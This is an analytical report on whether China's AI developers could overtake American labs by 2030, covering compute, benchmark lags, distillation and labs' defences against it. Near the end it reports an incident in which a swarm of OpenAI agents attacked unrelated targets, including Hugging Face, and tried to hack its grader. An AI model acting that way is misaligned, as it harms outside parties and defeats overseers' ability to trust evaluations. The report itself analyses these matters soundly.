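| Talent | US ahead, by a shrinking margin | 7,479 American papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2021–2024 against about 3,700 Chinese ones, but the Chinese yearly number nearly quadrupled |
| Adoption | Unclear | China had more patents on generative AI |
| Model performance | US ahead by three to six months | Arena ratings |
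| Compute | US well ahead | A forecast of 14.3 million AI chips in the US and 4.8 million in China by the end of 2025 |

Insikt Group found no pillar on which China clearly led. It judged that China was unlikely to surpass the United States "sustainably" by 2030 and would probably be a close second, with models that might beat American ones at times or in some sectors. It uses the US intelligence community's scale, on which "unlikely" means a 20 to 45% chance. It assumed that American developers would keep up their pace.

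Some of the assessment now looks wrong. Insikt Group cited reports that Chinese data centres were using only about 20% of their capacity, and thought that reasoning models would reduce the need for huge training clusters. But by late 2026, Moonshot expected its major releases to come half as often if it lost the compute it rents abroad. Insikt Group also counted chips without adjusting for how powerful they were, which made the American advantage look like three to one. Measured in computing power, the US has about seven times as much AI compute as China.

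The estimate of a three-to-six-month lag is also out of date. It came from Arena, and later indexes built on harder tasks have mostly shown a longer lag. Even on Arena, Insikt Group seems to have been slightly generous to China. It put R1 less than three months behind, but in its appendix R1 scores 1,357 points, about the same as the 1,355 for OpenAI's o1-preview, which was released four months earlier.

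Insikt Group thought the lag was shrinking. In its data, the American lead on Arena fell from 125 points in January 2024 to 49 in March 2025. A year later it was 39, so most of the narrowing had happened by March 2025. The remark about leading at times holds up better, since Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding on Arena in July 2026.

### What Chinese developers said in January 2026

At AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, warned against thinking that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. He said that "our gap might still be widening", because most American models are closed, and Chinese companies were releasing open models partly to make themselves feel good (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026, partial translation).

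At the event, the moderator asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years (between January 2029 and January 2031). Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question. When pressed for a number, he said 20%, and added that this was already very optimistic. A second translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), gives the same figure, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* (2026) misreports it as "less than 20 percent".

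Lin's main reason was compute. He thought the United States might have ten to 100 times as much as China. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while just meeting customers' demand took most of his side's. The Institute for Progress's estimate that the United States has 16 times as much training compute is near the bottom of his range.

Lin's 20% was an off-the-cuff guess, but he was speaking publicly about his own employer's chances and had little to gain from pessimism. Tang had little to gain either, since Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong when he gave his warning. But researchers who stress their shortage of compute may be hoping to get more of it, and the moderator ended the panel by calling for more investment and more chips. Another panelist, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, disagreed with Lin and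 thought the probability was quite high.

Frontier displacement is also a stricter test than the moderator's question, because a company could be widely seen as the leader in 2030 without Chinese models being clearly ahead in every month of the year. Lin's 20% would therefore imply a lower probability of displacement.

Tang's worry that the gap was widening is hard to confirm for that winter. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese model was seven points behind in December 2025 and six points behind in January 2026. The evidence for a wider gap comes from the following autumn.

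### Why following is cheaper than leading

A developer at the frontier has to find out what works, and most ideas don't. Suppose ten ways of improving a model look equally promising, only one works, and each takes 1,000 chips for a month to test. A developer that tries them in random order will need 5.5 tests on average, while a rival that knows which one worked needs only one test.

Followers can learn from papers, blog posts and staff who change jobs, and sometimes just from seeing a product. OpenAI kept o1's training methods secret, but the model's release in September 2024 showed that models could learn to reason in steps, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *The Imitation Trap*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites someone familiar with DeepSeek who thinks the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

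ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, compares following the leading developer to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. Some of its examples involve no copying of models. A developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks much more cheaply. It can also use more efficient training methods. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, a developer that trains a model seven months after the leader needs only about 55% as much compute to match it, provided that it knows the methods.

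The way of following that worries US companies most is distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Much of a modern model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is inefficient when success is rare. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, its developer has to run about 500 attempts to get one good example. A follower can get that example in about two attempts from a stronger model that solves the problem half the time.

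Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives an example of how well training on another model's answers can work. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But improving a small model this way is much easier than using a rival's answers to build a model nearly as good as the rival's.

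Two estimates suggest that following is worth roughly half the gap that would otherwise exist:

- ChinaTalk's December article puts Chinese models six to seven months behind, and says they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the United States. It relies heavily on the Institute for Progress's estimates, described in the section on compute.
- Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington organisation, told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

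Neither estimate is precise. If training compute grew at the slower rate considered in that section, a 13-month lag would become 17 months, and following would have to account for more than ten of them. The Institute for Progress checked its figure for distillation against other evidence, but that evidence came largely from DeepSeek's R1 experiments, which have the weakness just described.

### Evidence on distillation

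On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and distillation was the core of their development strategy. They bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, and also reached the models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from.

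Some of the agencies' details are unconvincing. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could at most have helped with later updates. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was then unavailable for three weeks before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot could have used such data in the last stage of training, but it had little time to build a model around it.

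China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and defended distillation as a common practice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Reuters reported that Chinese officials had also called distillation a standard technique at a private meeting in July, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

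For the same story, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. They describe researchers using American models to write answers and code, and companies selling software that automates the process. This leaves little doubt that distillation is widespread in China. But most of the student models in these documents are small and built for particular jobs, so they don't show how much China's flagship models gained from American ones.

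In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. That is over 200 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small model, although some of the messages may come from ordinary use, such as engineers asking Claude for help. Hindustan Times also notes that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, because a model can pick up those names from the large amount of chatbot-written text on the internet.

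In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil other developers' models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind, which suggests that distillation makes a real difference. But ByteDance had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023, according to a footnote in AI Under Heaven, and its Seed 2.0 was the best Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. If its staff obeyed that ban, a Chinese company can get close to the frontier without distilling closed American models, at least in ordinary conversation.

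The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking skills are a further clue that it was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of hacking. Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks but averaged only 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 76% for the best US models, which were tested with their filters switched off.

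This theory fits Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.2. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Yet Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to the agencies' advisory summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

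The evidence suggests that distillation plays a large role in Chinese AI development, but it does not support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core. A Chinese flagship model also needs pre-training on trillions of tokens, a design that runs efficiently on scarce chips, and its own reinforcement learning.

### The labs' defences

Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning, automatically flagging suspicious requests, and checking any reasoning that customers send back. In August 2026 they learned of a trick that exposed the hidden reasoning. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering this reasoning has since fallen from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer, and says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. It thinks the measures might cost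 5 to 7% of its revenue, which suggests it takes the problem seriously.

Help Net Security reports that the US agencies advised companies to go further, by secretly moving suspected distillers to weaker models or by varying the style and reasoning of answers to make them less useful for training.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards, and ChinaTalk's December article explains why some gaps will be hard to close. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on that reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding ability. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every action, and a distiller can check the code by running it. Coding is also where Chinese companies seem to have copied most.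 MiniMax's campaign, which focused on coding, made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February.

Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with the hidden reasoning. Its estimate of a nine-month gap assumes that the defences hold Chinese models back further. If the defences worked completely, ChinaTalk's figures imply a lag of 13 to 14 months, which would make China a distant second by the test proposed for 2030. The forecast of a close second therefore assumes that Chinese developers can keep following American ones in some way.

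### Why copying does not lead to overtaking

Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they relied on their own research, and copying cuts that lag to six or seven months. Better copying could bring the lag close to zero but couldn't put them ahead, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. To pass the Americans, they would have to make up the whole 13 or 14 months through their own work.

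Zhang made the same point to ByteDance's staff, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost. He said that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to surpass the leaders that way. The Information, a US news site, reported that his ban was meant to avoid angering the White House, though he could have had both motives.

Passing the leader requires original research, which takes compute that isn't serving customers and a willingness to use it on ideas that will probably fail. Yao said at the Beijing summit that Chinese researchers still prefer safer problems. He thought Chinese teams could usually master a method within months once someone had shown that it works. But few would take on long-term memory or continual learning (models that go on learning after release), because nobody knows whether these can be done. In Geopolitechs' translation,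 he also named OpenAI as the company most likely to find the next new approach.

Yao and Lin partly blamed culture, but a shortage of compute could produce the same caution. Suppose each risky experiment has a 10% chance of success. A developer with enough compute to run ten has a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough. A developer with a tenth of the compute can run only one, and will most likely end up with nothing. Copying a proven method is the sensible choice for the developer with less compute, however bold its researchers are. Lin and Tang both said that younger Chinese researchers take more risks. That should help within a few years if culture is the main problem, but much less if compute is.

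Commercial pressure also encourages copying. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, Chinese equivalents usually appear four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches something new. A former ByteDance researcher told the newsletter that some Chinese labs distilled Claude "just to be fast", because chips and good data were scarce and competition was fierce.

Lin gave an example of a risk he didn't take. A new chip takes about three years to produce, so in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still use the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2024. Lin didn't dare commit himself, and his team and the chip designers never developed a model and a chip together. Models still use the Transformer, and he said he regretted not pushing harder.

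The strongest objection to this argument is that copying saves compute, which a company could spend on original research. Beijing may agree. On 1 August the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, defended distillation as a legitimate way to keep AI development open, even though the party's latest five-year plan calls for technological self-reliance. AI Under Heaven suggests that officials may accept dependence in the short term to become self-reliant later. But Lin's account of Alibaba suggests that the saved compute tends to go to serving customers instead.

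### Chinese inventions

Chinese teams have invented important methods, so the argument doesn't depend on their being imitators. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. It also introduced a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which Alibaba adopted for its Qwen models. To get more performance from its Nvidia chips, DeepSeek wrote some of its code in a lower-level language than Nvidia's standard tools use. At the Beijing summit, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said his team had made training twice as efficient per token with an optimiser called Muon. He said the team had also found a way to keep it stable in a model with a trillion parameters.

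These inventions mostly make models cheaper to train or run. Tang has said that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models without developing their underlying principles. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work.

Efficiency gains could still help China overtake the United States, because halving the compute needed for training has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. But Chinese companies publish most of their methods, and US companies can adopt them within weeks and run them on far more hardware. Secret American methods take longer to reach China. Anson Ho of Epoch AI also sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better software faster, since they can run fewer experiments. A Chinese company that wanted to overtake might therefore have to stop publishing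 and give up some of the influence it has gained from open weights.

### Talent and data

Staff who change jobs can carry methods across borders. Most Chinese researchers in the United States stay there, according to Qian's figures cited earlier. Qian also reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the US in 2025. But even a few who return can bring back a lot of knowledge, because one well-placed researcher can explain what worked and what failed. Some knowledge also leaves illegally. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with trying to steal secrets about its AI supercomputers to help start-ups, including his own.

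China depends less on returning researchers than it once did. Recorded Future cites a study of 201 DeepSeek researchers, of whom 111 had trained and worked only at Chinese institutions. The number of Chinese students at US universities fell from about 370,000 in 2019 to 277,000 in 2023–24, so more of the next generation of researchers will probably train at home. This should strengthen China's own research but weaken its researchers' personal links to American companies. The effect will be modest by 2030, since a student who starts a doctorate now will finish around then.

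Qian reports that DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Its small staff makes DeepSeek's results more impressive but limits how many risky ideas the company can pursue at once.

Like methods, data costs a follower much less than a leader. A follower can buy practice tasks that US companies have already paid for, and use a stronger model's answers as training examples. A company trying to take the lead has to create tasks that no existing model can do, and pay experts to write or check the solutions. Older sources of data, such as human-written text, won't give China much of an advantage. Researchers have estimated that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032. In 2024 the largest openly shared Chinese collection cited by Recorded Future had 1.2 trillion tokens, while Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

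### Analysts in 2026

The close-second view became common in 2026, but its supporters are less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk's December article both start from a 16-fold compute gap and a lag of about six and a half months. Both conclude that China depends on American progress, and so argue that the United States could slow down AI development without losing its lead. US officials have drawn a more sweeping conclusion. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models (Broadband Breakfast). His conclusion would follow only if Chinese developers did nothing besides distillation.

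Others think the American lead is less secure. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Supporters of the close-second view agree that a gap of six or seven months is narrow, but differ with her over how easily it could disappear. In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society stressed that the distillation charges remain contested, but thought Washington was finally discovering that, besides controlling chips, it might have to treat the answers of the best American models as a form of technology transfer.

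The coming months should provide a better test of whether China is so close because it follows American developers. If so, the lag should grow as the defences against distillation take hold. The November limits on rented compute should also increase the lag, but the two causes should have different effects. The defences should hurt Chinese models more in mathematics and reasoning than in coding, where a model's actions remain visible, while a shortage of chips should hurt them in all three. And if ByteDance really doesn't distil its rivals' models, the defences should slow other Chinese developers but not ByteDance.

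## What could put China ahead by 2030, or further behind?

Analysts who expect China to be a close second in 2030 assume that Chinese developers will keep following American ones at roughly the present distance. Chinese companies could do better than that by removing the limits on their own research, or worse if American companies start improving their models too quickly for anyone to follow. The gap could also narrow if the United States slows down on purpose.

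### Yao Shunyu's three conditions

Tencent researcher Yao Shunyu disagreed with Lin Junyang's 20% estimate at the Beijing summit in January 2026. Asked how likely it was that "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team" in three to five years, he called the probability "quite high," in ChinaTalk's translation, but gave no number. He argued that Chinese companies replicate each new discovery very quickly and often do better in specific areas, as they had in manufacturing and electric cars.

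Yao said that if compute turned out to be the bottleneck, China would need a breakthrough in lithography and better software for its chips. Compute now limits Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before the 2030s, but the software could improve sooner.

He also wanted a more mature business market. He said many AI products for professional work still come from the United States because companies there are more willing to pay for them, so many Chinese teams look for customers abroad. One sign of some progress is that open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose sharply over the summer. But many of those customers are start-ups, and The Business Times reports that Chinese models face more scrutiny from US regulators, and possibly bans.

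Yao gave the most weight to people's willingness to take risks. He thought the core problem might be whether China could lead a new approach instead of perfecting someone else's. OpenAI started on this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, and he suspected that much of the difference in research culture came from the later start. If so, the later start should matter less by 2030, when the Americans will have about eight years of experience and the Chinese about seven.

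Yao didn't say whether China needs all three conditions. If it does, and they are independent, each would need about an 80% chance for the overall chance to reach 50% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). But they are probably linked, because a company with paying customers abroad can afford more chips, and one with spare chips can risk experiments that fail. That makes "quite high" easier to defend, but it also means that a lasting chip shortage could undermine the other two conditions.

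### Solar panels and electric cars

Chinese companies make most of the world's solar panels and electric cars, though they started behind Western ones in both industries. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says China already outdoes the United States at most advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure, such as solar power and high-speed rail. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology told the Beijing panel that the internet began in the United States, but Chinese companies soon caught up, and applications such as WeChat became world leaders.

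These examples are better evidence that China could succeed with cheap, widely used AI products than that it could lead at the frontier. A solar panel does one simple job, and buyers mostly compare the cost of the electricity, so a slightly less efficient panel sells well if it is cheap enough. Chinese solar manufacturers were also able to start with production machines bought from Western suppliers, whereas ASML can't sell its best lithography machines to Chinese chipmakers.

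Electric cars are a closer match for Yao's argument because they made decades of experience with petrol engines much less valuable, which let newcomers start nearly level. The equivalent in AI would be a method that made huge numbers of chips less important. Nobody can rule that out by 2030, but American companies could use it too, and with more chips. It also took China's carmakers more than a decade to become the leading exporters after the country began subsidising electric cars in 2009.

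Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy that doesn't require China to have the best models by 2030. On this account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it would accept models one to two years behind the American ones and try to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner than the United States.

The post estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. The formula from the section on compute gives 11 to 14 months for the same advantage. For it to be worth two years, effective compute at the frontier would have to grow only about threefold a year, much slower than any estimate in that section. The gap between American and Chinese models has mostly been smaller still, because Chinese developers learn from American ones.

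### The 2022 warning about 2030

In September 2022 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022). Its press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), warned that without dramatic action the United States could lose the technology competition with China. Some of the press reported this warning as a prediction. *Experts* (2022), an article on the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, opened by saying that China "will overtake" the United States and its allies by 2030, although its headline said only "could".

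The report itself was less gloomy. Its chapter on the economy, SCSP's *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage*, said the United States still led on several economic fundamentals. ForkLog's summary also seems to garble the part on chips. It says the United States depends wholly on China for semiconductors, but then warns that China could seize chip factories, which only makes sense if the factories are in Taiwan.

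The report's warning was conditional on US inaction, and it is hard to judge because the US government imposed broad limits on AI chips within a month. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two months after the report, and the most important models of the following years were American. ForkLog's version of the warning, that China will overtake the United States, has so far been wrong about AI models, though four years remain.

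SCSP returned to the question in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where it rated both leadership in AI and the direction of change "contested", each with moderate confidence. Some of its evidence suggests that China is in a steady second place. It noted reports that DeepSeek's V3 beat GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months before V3. It also said that China's open models were on par with closed American ones, which doesn't fit well with its statement elsewhere that Chinese models were competing with "second-tier" American ones.

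Such warnings were also common before 2022. According to ForkLog, Nicolas Chaillan, the Pentagon's former software chief, said in October 2021 that China had already won the AI race.

### Two indexes, two forecasts

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, written by the writer known as scaling01 just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, is the most detailed extrapolation from the summer of 2026. It fits curves to the scores of the best American and Chinese models on indexes from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, then extends them.

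| | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lag, from the nearest US models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Chinese lag, from the fitted curves | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| When the curves cross | Late 2027 | Never |

Small differences in the rate of progress greatly change when China would catch up. Suppose China is 6 points behind and the United States gains 14 points a year. If China gains 18 points a year, it catches up in a year and a half. If it gains 16, it catches up in three years, and if it gains 14, it never catches up.

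A few releases aren't enough to estimate a rate of improvement that precisely. On the ECI, Anthropic's models gain 25 points a year if scaling01 includes Mythos Preview and 18 if not. The forecast for the Artificial Analysis index is also inconsistent. To close a lag of 2.9 months by late 2027, Chinese models would have to improve nearly a fifth faster than American ones. But the article's closing remarks give early 2027 as the date they catch up, which would require them to improve about 40% faster.

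The ECI curves never cross, so the article asks instead when a Chinese model will reach 161, its estimate of Mythos Preview's score.

| Trend | Points gained per year | Reaches 161 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 13.8 | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 16.2 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| Best Chinese models | not stated | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

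Taken literally, the dates contradict each other, because the two companies catch up more than two months before the country does, and a country's best model can't be worse than its best company's. The mismatch arises because the trend lines are fitted to different sets of models, and it suggests that the central dates are uncertain by at least two months.

### Why the same models give both answers

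The Artificial Analysis index gives most of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese developers are strongest. The ECI gives more weight to mathematics. Kimi K3 did much less well on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Two estimates of Kimi K3's ECI show how much this matters. Before direct results were available, scaling01 estimated an ECI of 158.3 from the model's Artificial Analysis score, using the usual relationship between the two indexes. The first benchmark results gave 155.5. Kimi K3 was therefore nearly three points weaker across a broad set of tests than its skill at everyday work implied, a gap equal to about two and a half months of progress at Moonshot's pace.

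The choice of scale also affects how fast China appears to be catching up. Unlike the ECI, the Artificial Analysis index has a maximum score, 100, so the article fits S-shaped curves, which flatten near the top. The leader reaches the flat part first and appears to slow down while the follower is still on the steep part. To test whether the ceiling explained the catch-up, scaling01 converted the scores to log-odds, which have no ceiling. Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of progress than the American companies, so the ceiling accounts for only part of the catch-up.

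Cloutier and colleagues point out that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, which is a reason to distrust any long trend from a single set of tests.

The article offers several other explanations for China's fast progress on this index since the autumn of 2025. Chinese developers may distil American models, or train specifically for the kinds of tasks the index tests. It may also be easier to follow than to lead. Another is that the article covers only the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which may have been lucky. Under most of these explanations, Chinese models would come close to American ones and then stop gaining, rather than overtake them as the curve shows.

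### What has happened since July

China has not moved closer to overtaking the United States on either index. On the Artificial Analysis index, the American lead grew from three points in July to 18 in late November, when Tom's Hardware reported the scores. The article forecast that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on this index in February 2027, which now looks almost impossible because Moonshot would have to gain 18 points in three months even if Anthropic's score stayed the same.

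Part of the change comes from new tests. Tom's Hardware reported in September that Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the version of the index then in use, while the older Fable 5 had scored 60 on an earlier version. Plotting scores from different versions on one curve would make American models appear to get worse over the summer.

Anthropic's steep trend on the ECI, 25 points a year, has held up well. Extending it from Mythos Preview's 161 in April gives a score of 173 to 176 for a model released between early October and 11 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a record and higher than the trend from before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The match may be partly luck, because Epoch AI re-estimates its scale as new results come in.

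China is only now due to reach 161 points, which is 13 points behind the current frontier. If Moonshot and Z.ai reached 161 on schedule and kept up the same pace, one of them would match Fable 5.2 between October and December 2027, about a year after its release. That lag is close to the eleven months the article gave for matching Mythos Preview. The November limits on rented compute make even that schedule optimistic for Moonshot, which may not release Kimi K4 until mid-2027.

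A less demanding forecast could come true with a lead of only one month. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that "A Chinese lab overtakes the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", with Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples. It gives no probability. To count, the model must rank first for broad ability, not a single skill, and must still rank first after routine updates to the leaderboard.

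Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. It also came first in front-end coding on Arena, but the State of AI Report excludes narrow wins of this kind. If a Chinese company briefly reached the top, that could amount to frontier parity but not displacement. Neither Lin's 20% nor the 20 to 45% range that Recorded Future uses for "unlikely" measures the chance of such a brief lead, because Lin was talking about the leading company and Recorded Future about surpassing the United States sustainably.

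### AI that speeds up AI research

The most serious reason to expect a wider gap is that the best models now help build their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own work.

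Amodei can see the evidence inside Anthropic, but his company benefits from appearing to be ahead of its rivals. Fable 5.2's result above the earlier trend is consistent with his account, but also with a single large improvement unrelated to AI doing research.

A separate sign is the length of task that models can complete. In September, Mozilla estimated from METR's data that closed models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. Starting from ten hours, models would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in the spring of 2029 if the length doubled every four months, as scaling01 estimates, or in the spring of 2030 if it doubled every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates. Both dates assume the trend continues for more than seven doublings beyond the data, so they are weak forecasts.

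In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto cites AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and previously unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow, as the best sign that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. The July article had already described it as odd that Chinese models had produced no scientific breakthroughs if they were as good as the American ones.

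How much the gap would grow depends on how much research speeds up in each country. Suppose China is six months behind when research speeds up by 50% in the United States and by 20% in China. After two years, American companies have made 36 months of progress at the old pace and Chinese companies about 29, so the gap in ability has grown from six months of old-pace progress to about 13. China is only about nine months behind in time, because American companies now make 13 months of old-pace progress in about nine months. If research sped up by 50% in both countries, the gap in ability would stay the same and the time lag would shrink to four months.

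If AI agents do more of the research, they are unlikely to speed it up equally in both countries. Each agent needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments, and China is short of chips for both. However, Chinese researchers have strong coding models of their own and some access to American models through resellers. The Chinese model Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run faster.

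Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese planners don't really believe in this feedback loop, or they wouldn't accept being one to two years behind. If the loop is strong, "fast follow" is a bad strategy, because the gap widens while China follows.

### Stronger models that stay inside the company

Public indexes leave out models that companies use only internally. ChinaTalk estimates that this makes the true American lead about two months longer than the indexes show, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

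Longer delays would have an odd effect on the measured gap, because Chinese developers can follow only what they can see. The table is based on the assumption that they stay 6.5 months behind whatever the public can use, but never fall more than 13.5 months behind the models inside American companies, because their own research keeps them at least that close. These figures are the midpoints of ChinaTalk's estimates of the lag with and without following.

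| Extra delay before US release | Chinese lag behind models inside US companies | Chinese lag behind public US models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 15 months | 13.5 months | 1.5 months ahead |

With a release delay of 15 months, a Chinese model would top the public rankings even though its developers were more than a year behind. The proposed test for 2030 covers only public models, so it would then show a Chinese lead. Chinese developers would probably do somewhat better than the table suggests, because they would combine their own research with whatever they could copy. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

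### Larger models

The next American models may also be much larger. Mythos Preview is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters, and according to the July article, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Meta are working on models of that size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The article predicted that talk of China catching up would end once the larger models were on sale, and the wide gap on the Artificial Analysis index in November fits that prediction. But the article also said that the two clearest jumps in AI progress, from reasoning in 2024 and agents in late 2025, had nothing to do with size.

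Model size matters particularly for China because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. A model of 10 trillion parameters stored in the same format would need about 5.6 terabytes. Holding one copy of it would take 39 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which have 144 gigabytes of memory each, or 20 of Nvidia's R200 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. Kimi K3 would fit on 11 of the Huawei chips. Serving customers takes many more chips, and Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 lists at least 64.

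If larger models turn out to be much better, Chinese developers will have to either train them late or serve them to few people. If the gains from size are modest, developers can avoid most of this trade-off by using smaller models.

### A deliberate American slowdown

Amodei wants the industry to slow down. He was worried by the acceleration and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He thinks a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

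He proposed three steps that companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
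- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants chip controls and measures against model theft and distillation, so that China can't overtake others while they slow down. In a passage that Qian quotes, he acknowledges that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

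Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, but most estimates put the American lead at six to nine months. The United States could slow down for that long and keep its lead only if China also slowed down.

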